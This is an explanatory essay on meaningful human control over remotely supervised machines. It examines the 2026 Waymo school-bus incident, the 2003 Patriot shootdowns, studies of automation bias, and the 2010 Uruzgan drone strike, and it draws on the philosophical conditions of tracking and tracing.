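# Meaningful human control when operators supervise from a distance

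## What control means when the supervisor is far from the machine

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people know enough about an automated system, and have enough time and power to direct it, for its behavior to reflect their decisions and be their responsibility. The idea comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, and philosophers and engineers have since applied it to cars and other machines. The requirement is harder to satisfy when the person in charge sees the machine only through cameras and a data link, and harder still when that person supervises several machines.

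Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, came the other way, stopped, and sent a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The NTSB, the US federal accident investigator, gives these details in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report issued before it had determined the probable cause. The road safety regulator is still examining the wider pattern, and in November it opened a recall query into 2,895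 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

A human agent gave the last answer before that car moved, but deciding whether the agent controlled the car requires a more precise definition of control than "a person was involved".

### Where the phrase came from

Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on weapons law, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into use in April 2013 to criticise a gap in UK policy. Ministers had told Parliament that weapons would always be under human control, but a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensor data as "only a small technical step", and said this would be lawful if the system assessed the legal tests properly. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) argues that somebody always sets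 some parameters of a mission, so promising only "human control" excludes almost nothing.

The organisation therefore asked for *meaningful* control over *individual attacks*, and listed the minimum requirements. The operator and the planners need to know the context of the target area, why the system has suggested a given object, the aims of the mission and the likely effects. A human must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Two years later, in a briefing for members of Parliament, Article 36 (2015) wrote that control has to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer tells them to.

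As the phrase "meaningful human control" spread, UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noticed that speakers were dropping "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they meant control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack. States are still arguing about the wording in UN talks. The same ambiguity affects a fleet of cars. Waymo can change how thousands of vehicles behave by updating their software, which is a kind of control, but the agent in Michigan had a say in only one manoeuvre.

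### Tracking and tracing

The most influential attempt to define "meaningful" control is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, under which people are responsible for an action when the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. This is why compulsion or brainwashing excuses them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the operator and the machine together as the mechanism, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

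They call the first one *tracking*: the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. To make this exact they borrow from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. Let P be some fact that matters, for example that children are present at a target. The system tracks P only if

- were P true, the system would register P; and
- were P false, the system would not register P.

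Correct answers today are not enough to show meaningful human control, because its conditions also cover situations that have not arisen. For example, an image classifier told wolves from huskies without error, but it relied on snow in the background and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Tracking also requires the system's behaviour to change when the people's reasons change.

In Austin, P was "the bus has active signals". P was true but the assistant answered "No", so the car and its assistant together failed the first line, even though the car acted in line with the answer it received. A machine can act correctly on a human's answer and still be outside meaningful control if the human's belief doesn't match the facts.

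*Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. That person need not be able to act well at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven insist that the same person must have both kinds of understanding. They describe a case where programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. None of them satisfies the condition, even though all are conscientious. Distant supervision makes this split more likely, since the people who know the software and the people at the screens often work in different places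 and may work for different firms.

Writers on weapons disagree about whether people can keep meaningful control from a distance. Peter Asaro and others hold that a human operator must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Mark Roorda answers that commanders keep enough control without that if they follow proper targeting procedures before launch, because they then release the weapon only where it will behave as they intend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control in the morally relevant sense does not require nearness in space or time. But they disagree that such procedures are enough, because requiring commanders to understand a weapon does not ensure that they do. Control from a distance therefore seems possible, but it depends on the details of each arrangement and not just on a rule naming somebody as responsible.

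A system can also meet both conditions without being good. For example, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack controls the weapon and is culpable because of that control.

### From philosophy to driving

Between 2017 and 2021, a Delft team of philosophers, psychologists and traffic engineers tried to turn the two conditions into something designers could apply to cars. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, examines tracking in cars that switch between manual and automated driving, such as Teslas with Autopilot. It places the people who influence a vehicle on a scale according to how close their reasons are to the car's behaviour. A driver's intention to overtake now is close, a traveller's plan is further away, and society's norms about safety are further still. Designers who use the scale have to name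 whose reasons are involved, but it does not settle whose should take priority.

For tracing, the team built a scoring table, which Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, describe. Assessors score everyone involved, up to a maximum of 5, on four aspects:

- A: exercise of operational control
- B: human involvement
- C: ability to understand and use the system
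- D: understanding of one's own moral responsibility for it

For each aspect the best score among all the people counts. The scores then cascade, so that each aspect's result is the lower of its own score and the result before it. The final score is therefore

min(best A, best B, best C, best D).

A car with manual and automated modes received scores of 5, 4, 2 and 2, and an overall score of 2 out of 5. The operation of the car was well covered, but people's understanding was weak.

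The scores are judgements on a rating scale, so the 2 helps identify a problem more than it measures one. The method also has a flaw that matters for remote supervision. The table takes the best score for each aspect separately, so the scores for technical understanding and sense of responsibility can come from different people. The 2018 paper uses well-informed programmers and dutiful commanders as its example of a gap, yet they would score highly here. The team applied the method mostly in desk studies and simulations, and left remotely supervised vehicles for future work.

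*Automated Vehicles*, a later white paper by Calvert, Johnsen and George from Delft and the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, does include a control room. In its hypothetical example, a car is stuck behind double-parked vehicles and can pass them only by crossing a solid line. The car's settings forbid this, so it stays where it is unless a traffic management centre gives permission for that one case. A person looking at that particular street judges whether to make an exception, while the general rule still reflects the legislator's reasons.

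### Supervisory control and the loop

Engineers called this division of labour supervisory control long before driverless cars. Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define it as the human activity of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. The supervisor need not be far away, since an operator in a power station does the same kind of work. But distance was an early reason to study supervisory control. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, examined it for remotely controlled undersea vehicles.

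In a text from HFES, the professional society for human factors research, Thomas Sheridan gives a fuller breakdown of the supervisor's role into six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing faults, intervening and learning from experience. An arrangement can assign some of these to a person and leave out the rest. As far as the NTSB's account shows, the agent in Michigan had only part of the diagnosis to do.

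Public debate mostly describes control with three rough labels. A person is "in the loop" if the machine waits for their decision before it acts, "on the loop" if the machine acts unless they stop it, and "out of the loop" if it acts without them once somebody has switched it on. These labels distinguish only what happens if the person does nothing. They leave out what the person can see, how much time and which options they have, and whether they understand the machine. As Santoni de Sio and colleagues point out, people can remain technically in the loop, and legally liable, when they can no longer steer the system as they want. Researchers call that position a "moral crumple zone", because the human absorbs the blame for something they could not control.

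A single label, such as "in the loop" or "out of the loop", rarely fits a whole machine either. The Waymo car's remote human was out of the loop for steering and braking but in the loop for a question about a bus, and the software determined when to involve the human. The safety engineer Koopman writes in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that a car that requests help too often costs money and delays trips, while one that fails to request it may do something dangerous by itself. A supervisor who only responds to requests cannot prevent the second problem.

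### Driving, assisting and monitoring

A more useful distinction is who performs the driving task.

BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines *remote driving* to include anyone who steers, brakes, releases a brake or accelerates from beyond line of sight. It also includes a person who only watches the road, if the purpose is to make an immediate, safety-critical intervention. The previous year's version referred simply to someone able to perform the driving task from afar. The newer wording makes it difficult to describe a person serving as a safety backup as a mere observer.

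The NTSB uses the engineering body SAE's definition of *remote assistance*: information or advice from a distant human to a vehicle that is driving itself. The driverless truck company Aurora told a US senator that its specialists can only inform and advise, and that the truck's system stays in control and acts on a suggestion only if it can find a way to do so.

*Remote monitoring* is continual oversight, which according to BSI may cover one vehicle or more.

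| Role | Who drives | What the distant person contributes | If the person is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote driving | The person | Steering and braking, or watching in order to step in at once | The vehicle loses its driver or its safety net |
| Remote assistance | The machine | Answers, advice, permission | The machine waits, or decides alone |
| Remote monitoring | The machine | Attention, sometimes with a power to intervene | The machine carries on |

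The limits of assistance are disputed. Koopman's *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?* rejects the idea that assistants have no safety role. Someone who decides whether a car may pass a stopped school bus, or whether a light is red, is doing part of the driving, and Koopman would replace the single term with a range of roles from operator to maintainer. The Austin case supports this. "Advice" suggests that the recipient can check it against better knowledge, but a car that needs a person to tell it whether the signals are active may have little information to check the answer against. The three definitions still describe the designs correctly, but they are a poor guide to how much harm a wrong answer can do.

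In early 2026 Kenneth Vestly, a technician ashore in Norway, oversaw three cargo vessels at once in a trial with crews still aboard, as Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports. A related Norwegian project is aimed at ships that rely less on crews aboard. According to SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, its screens show only the most critical information in normal running and switch to a full picture when a ship raises an alert. If several ships run into trouble together, a second shore crew takes over some of the work. This is a sensible way to ration attention, but it makes the shore crew's knowledge depend on software recognising that something is wrong.

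### The time budget

Whatever the role, a distant person can affect an event only if the whole exchange fits into the time that the event allows:

**link delay to the person + time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + link delay back ≤ time available**

The link adds delay twice, because the picture has to reach the operator and the command has to return to the machine. Waymo (2026) reports median one-way delays of about 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. If the delay is the same in both directions, a round trip would take roughly 0.3 seconds for the US centres and 0.5 seconds for the others.

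Suppose a remote driver with such a link had to brake for an obstacle that appears 50 metres ahead of a car doing 35 miles an hour. The car covers nearly 16 metres a second and needs about 17 metres to stop under hard braking, so the driver has about 2.1 seconds before braking comes too late. The slower link takes up half a second of that. This leaves 1.6 seconds to notice the obstacle, understand the situation, decide and press the pedal, and a second's inattention would use up most of that time.

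Designers can shorten the left side of the inequality with faster links and clearer displays, but they usually gain more by enlarging the right. If a car can stop safely by itself before requesting help, the operator may have minutes to respond instead of two seconds. The machine must then handle every real emergency alone. Satisfying the inequality is also necessary but not sufficient for control. The Waymo car was standing still when it sent its question about the bus, so the agent was probably under no hard physical deadline, but still gave the wrong answer.

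Communication delay uses up part of the time a remote supervisor has to respond before they can begin. Divided attention makes supervisors slower to notice and understand a problem, since someone watching several machines may be looking at the wrong one, and performance falls past some number of machines. Over-trust, which psychologists call automation bias, lets a supervisor respond in time by accepting the machine's output, or the absence of a warning, without checking. The standard example is the Patriot missile crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

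### Three questions for every case

Control depends partly on what the person can know about the scene and the machine, including whether they see the scene directly or through a summary that software has selected. In *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024), a response to a draft from the UN talks, the organisation Article 36 asks that users have a "functional understanding" of a weapon, including what will trigger it in the place where they send it.

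Control depends partly on which powers the supervisor has and how much time there is to use them. The supervisor may be able to steer the machine, veto its actions, stop it, or only respond to its prompts. An off switch is the usual minimum, but Article 36 cautions against treating one as a solution in itself, and the arithmetic above is one reason why.

Designers must decide what a machine does when its remote supervisor doesn't respond, because people look away, links fail, and two alarms can arrive together. Article 36 demanded a positive human action before any attack, which made no attack the default. Other machines have no such obvious safe default. A driverless car that loses its link should reach a stable stopped state, which engineers call a minimal risk condition, without help. But a stopped car can block an ambulance, and an aircraft cannot stop in the air. In Austin, the car was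 already stationary and the children were still boarding, so while it waited, no reply from Michigan would have been safer than the one it received.

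## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air defence system that tracks targets by radar and shoots them down with missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Automation bias, the usual explanation among writers on automated weapons, was part of the cause, but the crews also had very little to check the machine's output against.

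In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot system fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the US Army Research Laboratory's review of the shootdowns, describes these options in *Patriot Wars* (2017) and adds that automatic mode gives operators few opportunities to influence what the system does.

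### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, was heading straight towards them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The battery sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a coded signal that equipment on friendly aircraft answers automatically, and received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence and killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives this account, which comes from the British board of inquiry.

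The board found several faults behind the Patriot system's misidentification of the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The software recognised such missiles by their flight profile and the lack of an identification friend or foe (IFF) reply. Its criteria were broad enough to cover missiles from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's IFF had failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could send encrypted queries, but it did not have the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They had no wide picture of the airspace, and the board thought a better one would have made them more likely to recognise the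 Tornado as friendly.

The fact relevant to the tracking condition is whether a missile was attacking the battery. None was, but the system registered one. The crew's check could not correct this error because the software had already used the missing IFF reply as one of its reasons for classifying the track as a missile. Checking for the reply again gave the crew no independent evidence.

Accounts of the battery's mode do not fully agree. Scharre writes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that each engagement needed human approval and that the operator accepted the wrong identification. Hawley blames both shootdowns on the Army's reliance on automatic mode. In either case, the crew could have held fire. The British board believed that waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, since the software would have reclassified the track as its flight path changed. But the Army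 had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and if the track had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them. US Central Command found that the crew had acted within the rules and were not negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The F/A-18

*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software and military accidents, recounts that two days later a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Nobody was hurt. By then commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Some units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone switched it back to "ready".

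On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his carrier when a Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to its command centre. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, reported it too and concluded that it was under attack. The two reports made everyone "increasingly confident", according to a Central Command summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

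There was no missile. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference. According to *Machine Failing*, such "ghost tracks" arise when Patriot radars work close together and follow the same aircraft, because their pulses can combine into a false missile trajectory. If that happened here, the second battery's report was not independent confirmation, because the same interference could have misled both crews.

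Central Command concluded that the command centre had ordered two missiles fired, but Hawley writes that the tactical director there gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready" and meant only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, which the director either did not know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile but found the F/A-18, and the interceptor hit the aircraft, killing White.

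According to Central Command, people decided to fire based on false information, but according to Hawley, nobody decided to fire. Hawley wrote much later, but he explains the mechanism in more detail, and his team had read the inquiry documents. His account also shows that a safeguard can fail when its users misunderstand what switching it off will do.

Neither account gives a decision time. The director could have kept the launchers on standby, and someone could have aborted the missile after launch. An Army board recommended a reprimand for not doing so, a recommendation Hawley considered hindsight. Central Command later announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

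The Air Force then took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley explains in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that the Army later replaced the standby workaround with Weapon Safe, a feature that requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. If the operator does nothing, the system therefore holds fire. This default would have helped in Hawley's version of the F/A-18 case, but much less in the Tornado case if Scharre is right that the operator had already approved the launch.

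### Close to the launcher, far from the aircraft

The Patriot crews were close to their weapons and had no satellite delay, but the crew that shot down the Tornado was still distant from it in the sense that matters for control. The aircraft was almost 18,000 feet up in the dark, and the crew knew it only as a symbol that had not replied to an identification signal. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, found that a battery could be "very much alone" because the links and software needed to share targets between air defence systems did not exist.

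The problem also occurs with newer equipment. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two friendly jets over the Red Sea and destroyed one, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that Navy investigators found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that the ship's command team could not help him regain awareness.

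The Patriot crews also lacked a sense of how often an alarm would be false. Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles during the war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1. If the software had mistaken just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and almost a third of its missile alarms would have been wrong.

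*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US Patriot units made 11 engagements, two of which (18%) were against friendly aircraft. The other nine were against ballistic missiles, so the only supposed anti-radiation missile they engaged was the Tornado. Trusting the software made sense against a barrage of ballistic missiles, but it was a poor rule for a single alarm of a type that had not yet proved real.

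Crews cannot tell from a symbol, in a minute, that the system may have misclassified a track, so they have to be warned beforehand. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but Hawley found that this knowledge had not reached operator training or procedures. The tracing condition is meant to rule out this split between knowledge and responsibility.

Hawley and *Machine Failing* disagree about how much better crews would have helped. Hawley thinks that expertise is essential and that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. *Machine Failing* puts more weight on how the Army bought its software, since operators could comment only when it was too late to change the design, and says that experience would probably not have reduced the risk by much. The British findings favour Hawley a little in the Tornado case, where a crew that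 knew about false alarms might have waited for part of the minute it had to decide, though the crew would still have needed a reason to risk their lives on the alarm being false.

Both shootdowns are weak evidence for automation bias in the strict sense. A person who accepts a machine's answer because no other evidence is available may be reasoning sensibly. To detect bias, researchers need cases where people had better evidence and did not use it.

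### Measuring automation bias

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick created such cases in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They gave students a simulated flying task with instruments that were always correct. Some also had a computer aid that flagged events and recommended actions, usually but not always correctly. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it.

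Operators make an *error of omission* when they miss an event because the machine raised no alarm, and an *error of commission* when they act on its wrong recommendation. Both 2003 shootdowns look like errors of commission. An earlier Patriot failure, in the 1991 Gulf War, resembles an error of omission. A timing fault caused a battery to miss an Iraqi missile that killed 28 US soldiers at Dhahran, although that crew had no reliable instruments to fall back on.

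The two errors have different causes. A follow-up study by the same three psychologists, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), traced omissions to lapses in vigilance, and commissions to a mixture of ignoring other information and believing that the aid had better judgement. Holding people accountable for their accuracy reduced both kinds of error.

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it.

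Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) reports the experiment closest to the Patriot task. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft and could change their answers after advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the overall pattern is more useful than any prediction about soldiers. The pattern suggests that a short introduction to a system could leave operators more trusting than no introduction.

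### Training, explanations and answering first

Experience helps, but less than one might hope. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified breast scans with the help of what they believed was an AI. The suggestions were deliberately wrong for 12 of the 40 test scans.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
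|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

The most experienced group resisted bad advice about twice as often as the others, but it had only five members and was still wrong more than half the time.

Training has a mixed record too. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that teaching people about the bias reduced errors of commission but not omission. Adding a second crew member reduced neither, which is relevant to any rule that requires two people to approve a launch. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey let trainees experience the aid failing. These trainees checked its later advice more thoroughly, but not completely. The Patriot crews lacked this kind of training, and it seems more promising than teaching crews about over-trust.

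Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT to 44 doctors who had already completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Doctors who received sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial cannot show how much the training helped, but it does show that trained doctors still did worse when some of the recommendations were wrong.

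*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether seeing a model's reasons helps people spot bad ones. The 457 US hospital clinicians in the study diagnosed 73% of cases correctly without help. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When images highlighted what the model had relied on, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and this improvement over the unexplained model was too small to distinguish from chance.

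There is better support for making people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ordinary explanations with designs that force people to think first, including one that asked for their own decision before revealing the AI's. The forcing designs reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it, and they helped people who enjoy effortful thinking the most. Participants liked these designs least.

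People can abandon a correct answer even after committing to it. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2025) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned initially correct estimates in 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

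Asking reviewers to do more work can also backfire. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman, Kern and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in a labelling task. Some had to correct any error they flagged, which made flagging more work, and they were more likely to let wrong suggestions through. Participants who were sceptical of AI from the start caught more errors.

Having operators answer first, before they see the system's label, would be difficult with a Patriot because they see nothing until software has turned radar returns into a track. A display could show speed, height and heading before it shows the label "missile". But that takes time, and ballistic missile defence leaves almost none, a point stressed in later arguments about weapons rules. It also wouldn't help with a ghost track, whose speed and height are false.

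### The joint error rate

People make mistakes without machines as well, so a high rate of automation bias does not by itself show that a machine should go. The fair comparison is between the errors of a person working alone, a machine working alone, and the two together. For a yes-or-no decision that a person reviews, the joint error rate is

**P(machine wrong) × P(person accepts, given wrong) + P(machine right) × P(person rejects, given right)**

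Experiments on automation bias mostly measure the second factor, how often people accept the machine's wrong answers. If the machine is rarely wrong, even a high rate of acceptance may add few errors overall. In the pathology experiment, AI advice improved accuracy on average, even though it led participants to change some correct answers to wrong ones.

In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. *Meaning-less Human Control* recounts that the crew reported the aircraft descending towards them when the ship's system showed it climbing. The paper attributes the disaster to the complexity of the whole arrangement, including confusing displays, and warns against simply blaming "human error". But a rule telling crews to distrust their machines would not have saved the airliner, because the system was right that it was climbing.

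In Jabbour and colleagues' study, the standard model, without explanations, raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 points, while the biased one lowered it by 11.3. If clinicians reacted in the same way and met the biased model in a share q of cases, a rough calculation suggests that the gain and loss would cancel when 2.9 × (1 − q) = 11.3 × q, or at about one case in five. Below that share, clinicians would be more accurate with the AI than without it.

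Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). Pairs of people and AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Pairing helped when people alone outperformed the AI, but hurt when the AI alone did better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved greatly since, so a human reviewer probably lowers average accuracy on more tasks now.

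An average error rate is not enough to judge a weapon. Scharre points out that people tend to make different mistakes, whereas copies of the same software can all fail in the same way at once. A machine with a lower error rate than people could therefore still cause a far larger disaster. The errors also have different consequences, since firing by mistake can kill a friendly pilot and failing to fire can let a missile through to the troops below. After 2 April 2003, when the Air Force held all authority to fire, Patriots did not launch at all. They shot down no more friendly aircraft, and, luckily, no more ballistic missiles came.

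## Military drone crews flying by satellite

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide and saw the aircraft only as a symbol. The crews of the US Air Force's Predator and Reaper drones can watch live video of a target for hours and steer the aircraft themselves, often from Nevada while the drone circles over another continent. Even so, time, pictures and manual control do not seem to be enough to give these crews meaningful human control.

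### The link and its delay

A crew normally has a pilot and a sensor operator, who works the camera and the targeting laser. According to *Drone, Inc*, by the campaign group CorpWatch, the aircraft carries two transmitters. One is a radio that needs a direct line of sight and reaches about 170 miles. A crew at the local airfield uses it for take-off, then hands the drone to a crew in the United States, who fly the mission by satellite, using the second transmitter. The local crew takes back control before landing.

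Drone crews communicate with their aircraft through a geostationary satellite about 35,800 kilometres above the equator. A signal from the crew to the drone travels at least 71,600 kilometres up and back down, which takes 0.24 seconds, so a round trip takes nearly half a second at best. Video compression, encryption and ground relays add to the delay, and accounts of Predator and Reaper flights usually give a full round trip of one to two seconds.

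The satellite delay is a nuisance for a camera operator but a serious danger for a pilot landing by hand. Suppose a gust tips a wing just above the runway. The pilot sees the tilt late, and by the time the correction reaches the aircraft, its tilt has changed. Seeing no response yet, the pilot pushes harder and then has to undo too large a correction. Each round can make the swing bigger. For this reason, local crews with a direct radio link handled takeoffs and landings.

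The table gives rough figures for a round trip of 1.5 seconds.

| Task | What happens during the delay | Can a crew do it by satellite? |
|---|---|---|
| Watching a parked vehicle | Nothing | Yes |
| Following a truck at 60 km/h | The truck moves 25 metres | Yes, by keeping a wide view or letting software track it |
| Guiding a missile to a fixed point by laser | The missile uses up 1.5 seconds of a flight of perhaps 25 | Yes, except for late changes |
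| Landing by hand at 50 metres a second | The drone covers 75 metres and may tilt or sink | Too dangerous |
| Dogfighting | The opponent turns | No |

Satellite delay also limits control over a missile in flight. A sensor operator who sees a child walk towards the target can move the laser to steer the missile into empty ground. But when noticing and deciding take two seconds and the link takes 1.5, the operator cannot divert the missile in time if the child appears less than 3.5 seconds before impact. The missile also needs time to turn, so the actual cutoff is earlier.

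Automated landing removed the need for quick manual control from the ground. The aviation news service AIN (2018) describes a demonstration in which a crew in California used only a satellite link to taxi a newer version of the Reaper at an Arizona airfield about 300 miles away and to start six automatic take-offs and landings. The pilot commands the aircraft to land, and its onboard computers correct for gusts without waiting for the satellite. The maker, General Atomics (2018), promoted the change mainly as a way to avoid flying a control station and a crew out to each base. The Air Force has since adopted the method for the older Reaper, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that student crews now learn to take off and land by satellite.

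Satellites in low orbit can also reduce the delay. At 550 kilometres, the trip up and down takes about four thousandths of a second, although compression and relays add more time. General Atomics has flown a Reaper with such a link and reports in *Capability Provides Global Coverage That Enables Operations Anywhere in the World* that early tests showed much less delay and that the link can be used in every phase of flight.

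Engineers have largely solved the problem of satellite delay for routine flying, mostly by automating the tasks that need fast reactions. A delay of a second or two also matters little when a crew has hours to work out who is in a vehicle.

### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

*Under Afghan Skies (2)* (Geographical Imaginations, 2020) reconstructs events in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, on 21 February 2010. At 2:45 a.m., three Chinook helicopters took off from a US outpost, escorted by an AC-130 gunship. US Special Forces and Afghan troops were going to search the village of Khod. Before dawn, the gunship's crew noticed vehicles on the road some distance away, and a Predator flown from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada began to follow them.

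The Predator crew watched three vehicles for more than three hours. Shortly before 9 a.m., Kiowa attack helicopters fired on the vehicles with missiles and rockets. The strike killed up to 23 Afghans and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). Everyone in the vehicles was a civilian, as Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* notes.

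Many people took part in the decision. The pilot and sensor operator in Nevada worked with an intelligence coordinator. Video analysts in Florida watched the same video and typed what they saw into a chat room. Two command posts in Afghanistan were supposed to assess the information. The Special Forces captain at Khod, who had to decide whether to attack, had no video and depended on what the Predator crew radioed to his air controller. The helicopter pilots joined late and received a target description that others had already settled on.

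The group began with a plausible theory. Intercepted radio traffic suggested that a Taliban commander was gathering fighters, and vehicles were moving in the dark near a US operation. The crew then read one ambiguous sight after another as support for it:

- The vehicles flashed their lights, which the watchers took for signalling.
- The passengers stopped at dawn to pray, and a crew member treated this as a mark of the Taliban, although most Afghan travellers would do the same.
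- The analysts reported possible children. The crew argued with this among themselves, and the version that reached the air controller was a single adolescent. He replied that a boy of 12 or 13 with a weapon was just as dangerous.
- The vehicles turned away from Khod, and the watchers concluded that the men were trying to outflank the soldiers.

The last item is the most telling because it shows that, by then, almost nothing the vehicles did could have cleared them. A convoy driving away from the village counted as an attack, just as one driving towards it would have. In terms of the tracking condition, the people and equipment together wrongly identified the passengers as fighters, and would probably have continued to do so whatever the passengers did.

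Major General Timothy McHale, who led the US Army's investigation, blamed both the Predator crew and the command posts. According to the report, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), the crew's reporting was "inaccurate and unprofessional", and they had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was not an attacking force. The command posts gave the captain no useful analysis or alternatives. CTV News reports that McHale concluded the order to attack was based on the crew's inaccurate information and commanders' flawed analysis of it.

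After the strike, the Predator's video showed women and children at the scene, but the special operations headquarters at first refused to report that civilians had probably died, according to Stars and Stripes. The *US Air Force Statement on Civilian Casualty Incident* (2010) accepted that the report had found problems with communication, experience and decision-making, and attributed them to both air and ground units.

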